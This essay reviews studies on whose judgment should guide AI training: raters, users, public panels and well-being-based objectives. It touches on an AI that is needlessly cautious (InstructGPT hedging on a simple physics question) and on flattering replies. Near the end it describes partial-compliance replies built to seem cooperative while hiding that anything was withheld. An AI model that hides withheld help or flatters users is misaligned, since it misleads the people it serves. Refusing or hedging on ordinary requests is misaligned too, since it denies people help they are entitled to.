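*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study of gratitude writing, an exercise intended to improve well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 401 people to write either a letter to someone they appreciated or a reflection on what they were grateful for. Half had an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The rest had an AI that asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced one of their hobbies, and left the writing to them.

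People could mark each question as helpful or unhelpful, and 110 people rated at least one. The share of questions each person marked helpful had almost no correlation with the change in their life satisfaction (0.07). It was also not significantly correlated with changes in gratitude, in the balance of positive and negative feelings, or in how morally uplifted they felt. It did correlate with how they rated the experience of using the system (0.33). With 110 people, the 95% confidence interval for the life-satisfaction correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.25, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The average share marked helpful was also high, at about 86%, which left little variation to compare.

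The randomized comparison was more favorable to immediate ratings. People rated the sentence suggestions as more usable than the questions, and their balance of positive over negative feelings also improved more with the suggestions. Life satisfaction rose in all the groups, with no significant difference between types of AI help. The researchers measured well-being just before and just after a writing task of at least 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether any improvement lasted. It also had no group that wrote without AI.

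Among the 199 people who received sentence suggestions, those who accepted a larger share of them rated the experience more highly (a correlation of 0.22) but felt less ownership of what they had written (−0.43). Accepting suggestions may not have caused these differences, since people who cared less about using their own words may have accepted more suggestions. Still, developers often treat an accepted suggestion as a sign of success, and someone writing a thank-you letter may have wanted the words to be their own.

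## Whose judgment should count when raters and users disagree

A mismatch between raters and users is a fault in the ratings only if the raters were asked to predict users' judgments. In Microsoft's writing experiment, workers found the AI less helpful when it made them plan first, but paid raters preferred the briefs the workers wrote that way. The raters were not wrong, because they weren't asked to predict how the workers felt.

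### What raters are for

A rater can stand in for the user, give expert evidence about an answer, or represent a wider public that has to live with AI. What counts as an error depends on the role:

| Role | Typical question | What counts as an error | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the user | Which response would this person want? | The user would have chosen differently | Ask users about the same responses |
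| Expert witness | Is this dose correct? | The facts are otherwise | Compare the verdict with evidence |
| Representative of the public | Should an AI give this answer to anyone who asks? | The panel doesn't resemble the public, or the count ignores part of it | Examine how the developer chose the panel and counted its votes |

Suppose a user hopes to hear that a mole is harmless, and the assistant recommends seeing a doctor. A rater who prefers that answer to a reassuring one may be right about which is better advice, even if the rating doesn't reflect what the user wanted to hear.

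Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a similar distinction from the developer's perspective. Raters may supply evidence about facts or a community's views, hold some authority because they represent the population, or extend the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time for. Coyne puts InstructGPT's raters in the last group because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". A rater in that role makes an error by siding with users against the guidelines, and the developer can overrule any label it dislikes.

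A developer who mixes these roles can spoil the labels. Dropping raters who disagree with staff makes sense if the raters are meant to extend the staff's judgment, but it biases a panel meant to represent the public. High agreement among raters is encouraging on a question of fact, but on a question that divides the public it may mean that the panel is too uniform. And if the guidelines only ask for "helpful" and "harmless" responses, one rater may guess what the company wants while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often disagree, though nobody has tested this.

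Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Knowledgeable raters would judge facts such as medication doses, a sample of the community would judge what is offensive, and a representative panel would decide how an AI should handle political controversy. Coyne would leave style mostly to the developer, because it owns the product. This last assignment is the least convincing, because a company can be entitled to choose its product's tone without knowing which tone helps the person using it.

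### The case for users

Users know what they are trying to do, but they leave much of it out of the prompt. Someone who asks for a recipe while standing in a shop may want only the ingredients, but a rater whose guidelines reward thoroughness picks the answer with six steps and a note on storage. Guidelines can also impose the developer's taste on everyone. InstructGPT, for example, learned to hedge when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

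Another argument for counting users' judgment is that adults are generally entitled to make their own choices, even poor ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the assistant should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

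The Model Spec has a fairly small set of hard rules that users can't override, such as refusing to help make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Users can change the tone just by how they write, but they have to explicitly ask the model to depart from objectivity. This gives users considerable control, although anyone who never changes a default gets the behavior OpenAI chose.

### The case for trained raters

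Raters can check an answer that a user would have to take on trust. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate an AI's answers over 18 interactions. Some answers were true and some were false, and in most conditions the AI sometimes refused to answer. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A developer who trained a model on these satisfaction ratings would teach it to guess instead of refusing.

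The result discredits users' judgment less than it seems to. Participants may have rated an answer as less accurate without recognizing that it was false. The questions also had known answers, so people had some reason to be annoyed when the AI said it couldn't answer. But a rater who had the correct answers would have rejected the false ones, which participants did not do in their satisfaction ratings.

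Trained raters can also be instructed to consider people outside the conversation. A restaurant owner who asks for a fake review of a competitor will be pleased with a convincing one, but the owner's thumbs-up won't reflect the harm to the competitor and its customers.

Being paid doesn't by itself give raters' judgment more weight than users'. Raters have a strong claim on factual questions when they have the knowledge and time to check the answer, but a generalist with three minutes per item can't check a tax calculation. On questions of value, such as how much harm to a competitor is acceptable, forty contractors have no special right to decide. They need some other reason for their opinion to count, such as representing the public.

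### Impulsive and reflective preferences

Even a developer who sides with users has to decide which of their preferences to follow, because people often do things they wish they didn't. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Similarly, the platform in the paper's model wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

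The model describes someone scrolling through a feed. An impulsive preference reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, a reflective preference decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective preference while the person is still interested.
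- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the person is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another.

The expected number of items and the expected net value of a visit are

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the person is glad about. The second covers the part when only impulse keeps them there, and each item leaves them worse off by *W*. If the net value would be negative, the person doesn't visit and both results are zero.

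Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. The platform tries two changes to its feed:

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Both changes nearly double the length of a visit, so the platform can't tell them apart by measuring use, even though one removes nine tenths of the benefit and the other nearly doubles it. If the platform makes the addictive feed slightly harder to put down, enough to raise *p* to 0.92, the impulsive part of the visit takes away 11.5, more than the 10 the person gains from the rest. The person then stops opening the app, and use drops from 19 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

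In another version of the model, the more tempting items are also more valuable. As their pull gets stronger, use and welfare rise together up to a point, then diverge.

The model assumes that the reflective preference is what the person really wants, but people can be too strict with themselves. Someone might resolve to read only serious novels, for example, and then enjoy none of them. The model also fits a feed better than an assistant, because a chatbot user normally has to write a message to continue, which leaves a moment to reconsider. A chatbot that ends each reply with a tempting offer may shorten that moment.

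If people do have both kinds of preference, a developer also has to decide which one a stand-in rater should predict. When an AI compliments a user, a rater may predict what the user will think of the compliment next week better than the user's own click does, because the rater isn't the one being complimented.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm favored tweets it predicted people would engage with, such as by replying or lingering. Twitter's own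 experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement-based algorithm's choices to those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18). The algorithm also picked angrier tweets, and its political tweets expressed more hostility toward the reader's opponents or allies.

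The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and people saw fewer tweets by their opponents. So what people say they want can be calmer than what they click on and still be one-sided.

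In a further version, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the reader's opponents. Adding this social goal to users' preferences greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. These simulations were exploratory and chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so results might differ on a full platform. A quick answer about a single tweet is also only slightly more considered than a click.

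### Training for well-being

Another option is to train AI systems to improve users' lives rather than to earn their approval. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI provider offer at least one optional mode trained this way. Ordinary preference training would remain for tasks such as coding and summarizing. For personal matters, users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

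One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, and a rater who sees one exchange at a time has no reason to object. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

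1. Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out for the user.
3. Follow users up over time, and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

The cheapest signal to collect would require raters to make expert judgments about psychology. The developer would also need evidence that the features they judge lead to better outcomes, or it would be replacing one unreliable proxy with another.

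A serious objection is that follow-up answers are sparse and noisy, and that collecting them could become a pretext for surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already shape people's lives by optimizing for engagement without checking the results. That is a good reason to measure well-being, but it doesn't make the measurements precise enough for training. The month-long trial of warm and distant chatbots included about 2,000 people and found no difference in their emotional health. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model would usually be looking for even smaller effects.

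Critics may also call the proposal paternalistic, because someone has to decide what a good life is. The response is that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback, and can switch it off, although the researchers concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Choosing a coach in a calm moment lets users put their reflective preference first. But a one-click override lets them dismiss the coach just when they most need its advice, while a much harder override restricts a choice they want to make. Those who would benefit most may also never turn the mode on, since most people offered a choice of styles in an earlier study picked the flattering one.

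### Asking the public

Some developers have asked members of the public how AI should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

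The 80% figure is a rough guide at best. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the Model Spec. That could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. Participants also judged each prompt on its own, without considering, for example, how a permissive rule on political persuasion might work across millions of conversations.

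OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these rankings suggested and postponed or rejected others. It was less willing to change rules with higher authority, and it didn't ask participants to approve the final wording. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while the company kept the authority. That is defensible as long as the company doesn't present the result as the public's decision. Coyne warns that developers can otherwise appear to share responsibility for rules they still control.

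A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants had rated and written a total of about 15,000 criteria for good responses to specific prompts. Scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of new responses, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Even a good summary of public opinion is therefore a weak guide to what one person will prefer. The shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers note that it often reflects the dominant views.

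Other exercises ask the public for principles or moral intuitions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered principles through an online deliberation platform and trained a model to follow them. In *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 Americans discussed divisive cases, such as a request for advice about abortion, and the organizers compiled what they called the "wisest" moral intuitions. This method seeks considered values instead of counting opinions, but it needs a fair way to decide which values are wiser. General opinion surveys are larger but less useful for judging particular answers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that cognitive dependence was their second most common fear about AI, after job losses, but this result isn't enough to decide when an assistant should decline to write someone's essay.

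### A refusal that the user dislikes

In one of CoVal's prompts, an imagined manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Suppose the assistant declines to help and warns of the legal risks, and the manager gives it a thumbs-down.

If the manager's approval is the standard, the refusal was a mistake. Waiting for his more considered judgment may not help, because he could hold the same view a month later. Kleinberg and colleagues model a conflict within one person, whereas this conflict is between the manager and the women he won't hire. A stand-in rater who predicts his view perfectly will also rate the refusal as a mistake. Here the developer would get a better label from a rater who fails to predict his view, which is a good reason not to ask for a stand-in at all.

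An employment lawyer can say whether a tactic is legal, but that expertise doesn't settle whether an assistant should recommend a legal one. A public panel has a better claim to decide that, since it includes people whom the tactic would harm. CoVal's participants disapproved of helping the manager even by legal means, and favored warning him and challenging the stereotype. Their views on tone were less clear, as they approved both of stating a moral objection and of staying neutral and non-judgmental. Public panels can be wrong too, and a majority might support refusing requests that matter a great deal to a minority.

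A well-being mode would handle this case badly if it considered only the manager's well-being. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others, but they also want users to be able to overrule the assistant. For requests like this one, their mode would need rules that the user can't switch off, like those in the Model Spec.

Evidence suggests that users' dislike of a refusal is a poor guide to whether it was justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 paid participants read requests and were asked to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious motive for making them. They preferred full compliance in both cases, and the motive had a negligible effect on their ratings. People with real malicious motives might react differently, but they probably would not like refusals more. Meta's model of users' heart reactions also sometimes penalized appropriate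 refusals.

Users' behavior after a refusal is also hard to interpret. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after a chatbot refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. In logs from older models, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of 13 comparisons and had no clear effect in the other six. In one of those six, users appeared more likely to write again, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the request. A user who gives up after a refusal would count as lost engagement, even though giving up may be the best available outcome.

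Users' reactions are more useful for deciding how to refuse. Nahar and colleagues found that explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people reacted best to partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But these replies were deliberately vague and meant to appear cooperative without admitting that anything was withheld, so some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice the refusal. An honest version would tell the manager what the assistant won't help with and then explain the law. Users' ratings could help a developer choose the wording.
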